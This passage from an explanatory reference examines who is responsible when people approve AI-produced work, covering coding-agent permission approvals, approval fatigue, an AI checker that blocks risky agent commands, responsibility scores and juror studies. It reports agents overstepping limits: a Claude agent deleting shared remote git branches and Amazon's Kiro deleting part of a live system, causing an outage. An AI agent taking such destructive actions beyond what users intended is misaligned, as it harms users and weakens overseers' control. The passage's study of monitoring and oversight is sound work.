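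The 88 per cent covers every change that took at least three rounds of human instruction. Changes that took fewer counted as autonomous. The figure would therefore include a change for which an engineer typed three short messages, even if she never read the code. It measures how much people steer the agents, so it can't show that anyone checked the results.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published similar figures in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but did none of it fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. The figures depend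 partly on Claude's own judgement, because Claude researched how staff carried out each task and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

How much human help AI agents need varies with the length and type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. A company that wants to reduce review should therefore decide separately for each kind of work.

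### How often users approve an agent's requests

An agent writes code for someone to read later, but it also runs commands as it works, and some of them can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to the company's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

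Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate is unsurprising. A better sign of inattention to permission requests is that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some of that difference may come from taste, since a user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. But a plan is also easier to judge, because it describes what will happen to her project, while a permission request may be one line of code that she can't read.

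Users also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* analysed millions of interactions. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. The rate at which they interrupted the agent also rose, from 5 to about 9 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users interrupt more when something seems unusual.

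These users no longer approve actions in advance and watch the agent instead. That may be a sensible use of their attention, because they can save it for moments that seem to need it. However, people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. An agent that runs without stopping also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic calls it "approval fatigue" when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Automation bias can make it worse, but even a user who doesn't trust the agent can get tired of its approval requests.

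To measure how well people check these requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The researchers also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks an agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. The following breakdown is based on Anthropic's totals.

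| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. If the company had used both, the testers would have blocked only six commands beyond the 937 that auto mode blocked.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests, which is consistent with fatigue. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Some may never have read the requests, and others may not have understood them. OpenAI has seen users of its coding agent, Codex, approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, and blames a lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue or both.

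The testers were also working on a made-up project and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic, which sells the product, ran the comparison, and its post doesn't include the number of harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the same sessions. Still, the testers did badly enough that a company shouldn't treat a record of clicks as evidence that anyone checked the commands.

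### Alternatives to asking every time

A company can let the agent take certain actions without asking. Claude Code has a built-in list of allowed actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and users can write rules to allow others. These rules can be far too broad. OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", and a Python program can do almost anything. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were just as broad.

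Whoever writes a rule that approves an agent's commands in advance should be responsible for what the rule allows, as Baum and colleagues argue about people who set an agent's limits in advance. A developer who allows all Python commands can't defend herself by saying she never saw the one that deleted a table, because she approved it along with all the others. She has a much better excuse if her employer set the rule or if it came with the product.

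Another option is to approve low-risk steps automatically and check the rest with a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, a quick filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check then reviews what the filter blocked. The checking model is given the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the result. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

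In an early test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the two steps together blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. They missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

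When auto mode lets a harmful command through, no person has approved it. The developer of the checking model is responsible for how well it works and for being honest about what it misses. The deployer is responsible for choosing where to use it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so a company that leaves such changes to auto mode has ignored that advice. The user is responsible for the instruction she gave and for any warning she ignored, but it would be unfair to treat her as having approved a step she never saw.

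This matters more when auto mode is the default, because a manager can then hand over approval without changing a setting. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its other Claude apps. Companies should record who decided to keep the default, just as the hospital records who reduced its review.

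Companies can also let agents act freely where people can undo the result. Anthropic lets agents make edits inside a project without a check, partly because developers can review them later in the version history. But someone has to notice the mistake in time. The credit company can restore its old code in minutes, but that won't recover the money its customers have lent to failing shops. Whoever classed the change as reversible should answer for that mistake, and whoever was assigned to watch the release should answer for ignoring signs of trouble.

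A company can require a senior engineer to approve the most dangerous steps. She may know things that a junior colleague doesn't, such as which system depends on an old database. She would be responsible for her decision, and the junior colleague would be responsible for telling her honestly what the change does. This works only if she gets few requests. If she had to approve every change from five engineers who each produce 70 a week, she would have about seven minutes for each, even if she spent her whole forty-hour week on them, and she would be blamed for problems she didn't have time to find.

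At a large AI company, people see only a tiny share of what agents do. IT之家 reports that in August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitoring blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts of finished work each week, and human reviewers receive about 50 of the highest-priority ones. Reviewers can answer for the transcripts they read, but Anthropic is responsible for the ranking that determines which ones they see.

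### Deleted branches and a cloud outage

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents involving its agents. In one incident, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared copy of the code. In an example Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server and deletes those that match a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

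Anthropic says that the model was "overeager", meaning that it took initiative in a way the user didn't intend, but doesn't say whether anyone approved the command. This affects who was responsible, because a user who saw the word "remote" and clicked "approve" could have prevented the loss, while a user who had switched off approval requests had already given up that chance. The vague instruction and the access that let the agent delete other people's branches also contributed.

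In December 2025, an Amazon tool that shows customers their cloud costs stopped working in one region. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, after which it deleted and recreated part of the system. Amazon instead blamed user error, saying that an employee had broader permissions than intended and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. Afterwards, it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

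Neither explanation is complete. Kiro could not have deleted anything without the permissions, but they would have done no harm if no person or AI had used them to delete a working system. Amazon's explanation focuses on one employee, yet Amazon responded with a new company rule, which suggests that the old rules were also at fault. Anthropic's explanation focuses on a model, which can't be held responsible. Anthropic both built the model and employed the person using it, so it is responsible for the deleted branches whether the model or the person was more to blame.

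### What developers expect of code review

In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2026), Dorner, Thode and colleagues surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank between December 2024 and November 2025. The median developer spent about three hours a week on code review. Asked about the next five years, 47 per cent expected to spend more time on it, 30 per cent about the same and 23 per cent less.

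The questions did not focus on AI, but many developers brought it up when asked what would change. They expected AI to catch routine mistakes first, and human reviewers to concentrate on the design and on whether the code suited the business. Several said that a person would still have to review AI-generated code for legal reasons, and one mentioned avoiding lawsuits against the company.

Dorner and colleagues conclude that developers remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who evaluates the code. A tool may write the change, find its defects and propose fixes, but it can't take responsibility for any of them. One developer expected to have to review both the code and the AI's review of it, which would make the approver responsible for more without necessarily giving her more time. Another doubted that AI could both write and review code, because it would miss its own mistakes.

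The survey suggests that developers expect to remain responsible for the code even as they write less of it. But it recorded their expectations rather than their experiences, and coding agents improved a great deal while it was running. It also can't show whether courts or employers hold approvers responsible in practice.

### Owning the judgments a person can defend

Ye proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints" to address unowned judgment. An institution chooses the decisions for which a person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. The institution doesn't need a record of every prompt, and the idea doesn't have to be the person's own. In peer review, Ye would accept an objection written by a model if the reviewer has assessed it independently and can defend it.

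Ye discusses peer review and journalism, but the proposal also suits the credit system. The approver can't defend all 400 lines after looking at them for two minutes. She could defend a decision about which applicants will now get loans that the old system would have refused. To make that decision, she would have to ask what happens to a shop with two empty months and no history of closing, and she would then find the mistake. Someone else could be responsible for the decision to release the change, including how to undo it and what to watch for besides crashes.

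That leaves most of the code without anyone who can explain it line by line. The head of engineering could be responsible for the decision to rely on automated checks for those lines, and would have to explain why the checks were good enough. Otherwise, the company would have taken responsibility away from the approver without giving it to anyone else.

The proposal doesn't excuse a careless approver, because the checkpoints specify what she must be able to explain. But the company shouldn't ask her to approve decisions she has no time or training to assess.

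The proposal comes from a short position paper, and Ye has not tested it. In practice, an approver can ask the agent to write her explanation for her. Ye accepts that a record of how someone used AI can't show whether she has really taken responsibility for the result. A manager could find out more by picking a few changes a month and asking the approver a question about each one in person.

Ye also argues that people must be able to say how they used AI without automatically losing credit for their work. Journalists in Chinese newsrooms, for example, often hid their use of AI because colleagues might think them lazy. If an engineer hides an agent's role for the same reason, the approver will assume the engineer has already thought through the code, and she won't know that she is the first person to read it.

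## Measuring how much the reviewer contributed

Utah puts a physician's name on every renewal, and a software company can record who approved each change, but neither record shows how much that person contributed to the decision. Douer and Meyer (2018) propose a way to calculate that contribution in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. Their score measures causal responsibility, not blame. Their main example is an autonomous weapon, but the mathematics also applies to loans and prescriptions.

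### Entropy and the responsibility score

The score uses entropy, which in information theory means the amount of uncertainty about a result. Suppose someone has to guess a loan officer's next decision without seeing the file. If she approves half of all applications, the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. If she approves 90 per cent, it falls to about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "approve" will usually be right. If she approves everything, it is zero. For a decision *X* whose possible results *x* have probabilities *p*(*x*), the formula is:

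*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

Now suppose the guesser sees the AI suggestion, *Y*, before guessing. The conditional entropy, *H*(*X*|*Y*), is the average uncertainty that remains. To find it, one calculates the entropy of the officer's decisions separately for each kind of suggestion, then averages the results according to how often the system makes each suggestion. The responsibility score is the share of the original uncertainty that is left:

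Resp = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

A score of 0 means the suggestion determines the decision, as it does when the officer accepts every suggestion. A score of 1 means her decisions don't depend on the suggestions. If she makes the same decision in every case, there is no uncertainty to divide up, so the score is undefined.

Douer and Meyer also predict the score of a perfectly rational reviewer. Their prediction depends on the sensitivity of the reviewer and the system, meaning how well each can tell two kinds of case apart, such as collapsed and healthy lungs. The more sensitive the system is relative to the reviewer, the more she relies on it and the lower her score. In their example, her score falls below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero above three times. If they are equally sensitive, she scores between 40 and 60 per cent when both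 are good and between 60 and 80 per cent when both are poor, because she gains little from following poor advice.

The score also rises if the reviewer and the system's designers disagree about which mistakes are worse. When the system was three times as sensitive as the reviewer but used a very different threshold, her predicted score rose from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

This assumes the pattern of decisions stays the same over time. The testers in Anthropic's coding study caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and a single score for the whole session would hide that decline. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the score at different times.

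### A score for Utah's physicians

Utah's figures on Doctronic's prescription renewals are enough to calculate a rough score. Neither the state nor the company has published one, so the calculation below is this reference's own. It counts each case the AI passed to a physician as a suggestion to refuse the renewal. It also assumes physicians approved the 31 per cent of those cases in which they found the AI overly cautious, and refused the rest.

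| AI suggestion | Share of requests | Physicians approve | Entropy of their decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 72% | 91% | 0.4365 bits |
| Pass to a physician | 28% | 31% | 0.8932 bits |
| All requests together | 100% | 74.2% | 0.8237 bits |

Resp = (0.72 × 0.4365 + 0.28 × 0.8932) / 0.8237 ≈ 0.69

Physicians departed from the AI's suggestion in only about 15 of every 100 requests, so the score of 69 per cent isn't the share of decisions they made. The score is much higher than the departure rate because even rare departures leave a lot of uncertainty if nobody can predict them from the suggestion.

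If 97 per cent, which includes second opinions, replaces 91 per cent, the score falls to about 0.52. The AI and the physicians are the same in both calculations, and only the rule for counting disagreement has changed.

A higher score is not necessarily better. Suppose two physicians each refuse 9 per cent of the recommended renewals. One picks out the dangerous ones and the other refuses the same number at random. If they treat the remaining cases alike, both score 0.69. If the second physician refused 20 per cent at random, her score would rise to 0.83, and if she tossed a coin for every request, it would be 1. A physician who always did the opposite of the AI's suggestion would score 0, because anyone who saw the suggestion could predict her decision.

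The formula has this weakness because it counts as the reviewer's contribution all the variation that the suggestion doesn't explain. For a perfectly rational reviewer, that variation comes from something she knows and the system doesn't. Real reviewers are also inconsistent, and the State of Utah's slides suggest that some of the 9 per cent may depend on which physician got the case. Some of it was probably sensible caution, since TechTarget reports that in those cases physicians wanted more information, such as lab results.

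The score also depends heavily on what physicians decided in the cases that the AI passed on. If they had approved none of them, the score would be 0.34 instead of 0.69. Leaving those cases out would give a score of 1, because the AI recommended renewal in all the remaining cases, so its suggestions couldn't explain any variation in the decisions.

Another reason to treat 0.69 as an upper limit is that Douer and Meyer's general formula accounts for everything the machine contributes, including the information it collects, and Doctronic's AI also interviews the patients. Someone who knew both the patients' answers and the recommendation could predict the physicians' decisions at least as well as someone who knew only the recommendation, so including the answers could only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Taken literally, the general formula would give 0 to a radiologist who reads the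 same image as the system and reliably corrects its mistakes, because the image alone determines her answer.

*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted research, argues against splitting contributions between people and machines by percentage for a similar reason. A person's idea may make an AI's lemma possible, and the lemma may make the rest of the person's proof possible. The paper also argues that a percentage has no stable meaning unless someone specifies what it measures. Douer and Meyer specify what theirs measures, but a reader who sees only "69 per cent" is likely to think it measures something else.

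To find out whether review helps, a hospital needs a measure that includes accuracy. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) separates the new information an AI gives a person from the person's failure to use it well. The hospital could do the reverse and measure what information the radiologist has that the system lacks, and how much of it improves the final decision. If she and the system rely on the same clues, she may have little to add, even if she often disagrees with it.

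### Two experiments with students

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the predicted scores with what people did and felt. They gave 60 students in Tel Aviv a simulated quality-control job. Each student saw a series of rectangles and decided which ones represented defective items. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green square showed how a classification system had classified each item.

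The rectangles were hard to tell apart for half the students and easier for the other half. Each student used a good system, which was right 87 per cent of the time, and a poor one, which was right 69 per cent of the time. Students lost one point for rejecting a sound item and two for accepting a defective one.

In a second experiment, 30 students were all given the hard rectangles and used two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from sound ones. One system's threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other system's threshold was so cautious that it flagged almost every defective item but also 65 per cent of the sound ones.

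In the table, "weak" students are those with the hard rectangles. The predicted score is for a perfectly rational reviewer, and the measured score comes from the students' actual choices. The last column gives the students' ratings of their own contribution, from 1 to 7.

| Students | System | Predicted | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
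| Strong | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak, second experiment | Good, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Weak, second experiment | Good, very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The predicted and measured scores had a correlation of 0.98, and the measured and felt scores had a correlation of 0.94. Both correlations are between six averages and show only that the scores rose and fell together. The prediction could still be far off, as it was for weak students with a good system.

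Those students intervened much more than was optimal. In the first experiment, they reached a sensitivity of 2.0 with the good system, while the system alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by copying it. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability. A manager who saw only the scores might take 46 per cent as a sign of more meaningful oversight than 12 per cent, even though the extra involvement was making the results worse. Strong students reached 2.6 with the good system, which was better than they or the system could do alone.

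The students' sense of how much they had contributed depended mostly on how good they thought the system was, and less on what they had done. The questions were about whether they had relied on the system and could have managed without it, not whether they would accept blame. The students also found out immediately whether each answer was right. A loan officer who refuses a good applicant may never learn that she made a mistake, so her sense of her contribution may be less accurate.

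### Scoring a single decision

The responsibility score is an average over many decisions, so an investigator can't use it to assess one bad discharge. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) add two measures for a single past event. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was.

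Their numerical example also works for an X-ray. Suppose the system flags a collapsed lung, but the radiologist sees strong signs that the lung is healthy and sends the patient home. The chance of a collapsed lung is 72 per cent given only the flag, 1 per cent given only what the radiologist saw, and 8 per cent given both.

The combined estimate is much closer to the radiologist's evidence than to the system's. Douer and Meyer measure this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap. The combined estimate is 0.58 from the system's evidence and 0.16 from the radiologist's. Her share of the information is the system's distance divided by the sum of the two distances, or about 79 per cent.

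To judge the decision itself, the investigator has to put a value on each outcome. In the example, a correct decision is worth 10 points, a false alarm −10 and a missed case −20. Sending the patient home has an expected value of 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 7.6 points, and keeping him has an expected value of −8.4. Reasonableness is *e* raised to the expected value of the chosen action, divided by *e* raised to the expected value of the best one. The radiologist chose the best action, so her decision scores 1. It was reasonable even though she supplied most of the information behind it and it harmed the patient, whose lung had collapsed.

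The reasonableness measure has a technical flaw: its scores depend on the units used for the payoffs. Keeping the patient would score almost 0 in this example, but it would score 0.85 if every payoff were divided by 100, even though the radiologist would face the same choice. An investigator would therefore have to justify the units as well as the values. The investigator would also have to estimate how strong the evidence looked at the time, while already knowing how the case ended.

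An older formula, from Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's work on causation, defines a person's responsibility for an outcome as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on her action. The formula doesn't require probabilities or payoffs.

Suppose two radiologists both approve a dangerous discharge. If either could have stopped it alone, *N* is 0 and each scores 1. If the hospital stops a discharge only when both object, each would have needed the other to object too, so *N* is 1 and each scores 1/2. Under a simpler test, a radiologist is responsible only if the patient would have stayed had that radiologist objected, so neither would be responsible in the second case.

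The two scores add up to 2 under one rule and 1 under the other, so they are not shares of a fixed total. This fits Baum and colleagues' view of responsibility.

Douer and Meyer reject using the formula to design systems because it assumes a known outcome, while a designer has to consider many possible ones. This matters less to an investigator, who already knows the outcome. But the formula doesn't account for how hard the collapsed lung was to see, so a radiologist who missed an obvious one gets the same score as a colleague who missed one that almost nobody could have spotted.

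### What the reviewer's answer could change

Chiodo and colleagues classify arrangements as trivial monitoring, endpoint action or involved interaction. The type depends on what the reviewer's answers could change, regardless of how she usually answers. The distinction comes from computability theory, the study of which problems a machine can solve. An oracle machine is a theoretical computer that can put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the reviewer as that source.

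In trivial monitoring, the reviewer can only stop the machine, which would produce the same result without her. The machine computes what mathematicians call a total function. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine sends her one question that matters and returns her answer as the result. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can send her many such questions and keep working between them.

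The formal class can differ from what is practical. Suppose a route planner asks a driver twenty yes-or-no questions, which she can answer. In theory, it could instead list every combination of answers and let her choose one. That would be endpoint action, but the list would have more than a million entries, too many for her to compare.

The classification and the responsibility score can also conflict. A loan officer who is allowed to write her own decision is in an endpoint action arrangement, even if she accepts every suggestion and scores 0. An operator who can only stop a machine is in trivial monitoring, but her score could be high if she stops it often and unpredictably. Chiodo and colleagues describe the German credit-scoring case, SCHUFA, as an endpoint action arrangement that the court treated as trivial monitoring because lenders relied heavily on the credit score.

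They recommend involved interaction for safety, even though it makes responsibility harder to trace. For these cases they suggest that courts look at the House of Lords' 2006 ruling on asbestos claims. Workers had developed mesothelioma after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease. The court made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. Within months, Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma so that victims could claim full damages from any one of the employers. A court that divided damages between a reviewer's employer and a developer in this way would face the same objection, because a patient could miss out on full compensation if one of them was insolvent.

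### Whether a low score excuses the reviewer

How much a reviewer contributed depends heavily on the measure used. For example, suppose the loan officer who refused the kiosk owner accepts every suggestion without opening the statements.

| Measure | Result for the loan officer |
|---|---|
| Responsibility score over all her files | 0 |
| Her share of the information in this case | 0 |
| Reasonableness, given only what she had read | 1, if such recommendations are usually right |
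| 1/(*N* + 1) for the refusal letter | 1, because the letter needed her click |
| Type of arrangement | Endpoint action |

None of these results settles whether the reviewer deserves blame. Ye likewise says that records of who contributed what can provide evidence about accountability but can't determine who is responsible when a judgment shaped by AI causes harm.

A low score does sometimes support assigning little blame. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an Israeli cheese factory where an operator responds to an alert that a milk container is empty by pressing a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers the alert for a full container, and flushing it ruins the milk.

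The alert is right 99.975 per cent of the time. Even when the operator thinks a container still has milk in it, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. Checking takes fifteen minutes and costs the factory 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a container with milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average. The operator's best policy is to act on every alert, which gives him a score of 0.

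The researchers described a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. An operator at the factory thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, saying he could have called the supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. Two managers and a production worker also blamed him. The researchers asked only five people and call their answers anecdotal.

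The supervisor's objection is weaker than it sounds, because ignoring the false alerts would save the factory only about 1.3 shekels per alert on average. If a fifteen-minute delay costs 750 shekels, a one-minute call costs about 50, so calling about every alert would waste money. The objection would be fair if the operator had known that someone had just filled the container. The milk normally lasts about four hours, so he would have had much better evidence than the calculation assumes.

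A low score doesn't imply low blame when the person had a duty to refuse. A Utah physician who approved everything the AI recommended and refused everything else would score 0, but her job is to stop unsafe renewals. If she could see that one was dangerous and approved it anyway, her score would reflect her failure to do the job and wouldn't excuse it. The same is true of someone who carries out an AI's instruction to commit a crime. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts, and the person did. Participants judged the person more causal and more blameworthy when the roles were arranged this way. Their judgment doesn't prove that the person was to blame, but it is hard to see why following the instruction exactly should excuse them.

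The measures for a single event can miss negligent inattention because they start from what the reviewer knew when she decided. The loan officer knew almost nothing because she hadn't opened the statements, so accepting the suggestion looks reasonable. An investigator should also assess her earlier decision not to open them, taking her manager's target into account.

Comparing the predicted score with the measured one can help here. If a competent officer with enough time would score 40 per cent and this officer scores 0, she is probably not using information she could have used, and the bank should find out whether the cause is carelessness or the target. If even an excellent officer would score close to 0, because the system has all the information she has and uses it better, it would be unfair to blame this officer for following it. The bank would still need to test her with planted errors,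 since a careful officer who agrees with a very good system gets the same score as one who never checks its suggestions.

The responsibility score leaves out the choice to deploy the system, because it separates only the reviewer's contribution from the machine's. The 0.31 left over from Utah's 0.69 is not the software's share of the blame, because Doctronic decided what its AI would ask and the state agreed which drugs it could renew. At the bank, the manager's five-minute target lowers the officer's score and makes the machine's contribution look larger, but the manager gets no score.

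Chiodo and colleagues likewise warn against putting all the blame on the reviewer. They sort failures into five categories (machine, workflow, interface, person and outside pressures), and only one is about the reviewer. They make an exception for reviewers who are malicious or seriously negligent, but even then they hold the designers responsible for building in checks on what a reviewer can do. If the bank finds that its officers add almost nothing when they spend five minutes on a file, and it keeps the five-minute target anyway, it should answer for that decision when it refuses the next kiosk owner.

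## How jurors and onlookers assign blame

If a malpractice claim in the United States goes to trial, a jury usually decides whether the doctor was negligent. Researchers study how people assign blame by giving them a short written case, called a vignette. They randomly assign participants to versions that differ in one detail, such as whether an AI system noticed what the doctor missed, and compare the answers.

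### Overruling a correct warning

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and 682 read about one who missed a cancer. The participants were everyday people, not radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

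Each case had five versions. One didn't mention AI. In two others, the radiologist used an AI system, which also missed the abnormality in one version and flagged it in the other. The last two versions added an error rate. If the AI had missed the abnormality, participants learned that its false omission rate was 1 per cent, meaning 1 per cent of the scans it calls clear contain an abnormality. If it had flagged the abnormality, they learned that its false discovery rate was 50 per cent, meaning half its flags are false alarms.

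Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Missed bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI in the story | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
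| Flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Flagged it, and half its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist fared about 17 points worse in the bleed case and 13 points worse in the cancer case after overruling a correct AI flag than with no AI. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist didn't significantly help or hurt the radiologist. But each group had only about 130 people, so the true effect in the bleed case could plausibly be anything from an 18-point benefit to a 6-point penalty, and the study can't rule out that the AI's agreement helps as a defence.

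It can be fair to penalize a radiologist for overruling a correct flag, because the flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again. Bernstein suspects the penalty is larger than it should be because people think of AI as magic and expect it to get everything right. Knowing the AI's error rates may correct this expectation, which would explain why giving participants the rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. The rates had less effect in the cancer case, perhaps because participants saw the two diseases and their outcomes differently.

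Participants may also have drawn the wrong conclusions from the error rates. If half of all flags are correct, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which is a strong reason to examine it carefully. Participants seem to have taken the figure mainly as a sign that the AI was unreliable. A low false omission rate can also mislead, because it may mean only that the disease is rare, as with the Manchester chest X-rays. A jury would also need to know what share of bleeds the system catches.

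### Reading the same scan twice

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. In the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged bleeding on the brain scan, but the radiologist saw none, so the patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots and can make bleeding worse. The patient suffered permanent brain damage and sued.

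In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Of the participants who saw the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (75 per cent) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (53 per cent) who saw the two-reading version. The true difference could plausibly be from 11 to 33 percentage points.

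The 53 per cent is close to the 56 per cent in the earlier bleed case without AI. An independent first reading may therefore remove most of the penalty for overruling a correct flag, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

The study doesn't show whether participants credited the radiologist for looking twice or for judging the scan before seeing the AI's result. A third version, in which the radiologist looked twice but saw the AI's result both times, could have separated the two. This matters to hospitals because having a radiologist look twice at flagged scans is easier to arrange than having one read every scan first without the AI.

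Participants were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice and missed the bleed both times. Two readings are evidence of care, but they don't necessarily protect the patient. In the experiment by Agudo and colleagues, most of the benefit of judging first disappeared once people saw the wrong assessment. A hospital could therefore lower its legal risk without catching many more bleeds. A court should ask how long each reading took, because the file will list two readings even if the radiologist glanced at the scan for five seconds to unlock the AI's result.

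In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes double reading as a trade-off between time and liability that each practice has to resolve for itself.

### Accepting or rejecting unusual advice

A reviewer may also get advice that departs from normal practice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) presented participants with a case about chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. An AI system that the hospital used routinely recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted the advice or rejected it and gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, with higher ratings implying less liability.

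Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test in the United States and extended it to Germany. German courts rely heavily on independent, court-appointed medical experts, so the researchers also recruited doctors from four German university hospitals. The table gives the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose given | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
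|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Unusual, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 60.07 for German doctors' rating of accepted unusual advice, which must be a slip for 6.07 on a seven-point scale.)

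Tobia and colleagues considered that jurors might judge the doctor by whether she followed the AI, by whether she gave standard care, by both, or by neither. The results fit the model in which jurors care about both, which the researchers call "follow-both". In the 2020 ratings, a doctor giving any particular dose scored 1.22 points higher when it matched the AI's advice than when it went against it. Giving the standard dose added another 0.68 points, whether or not the AI had recommended it.

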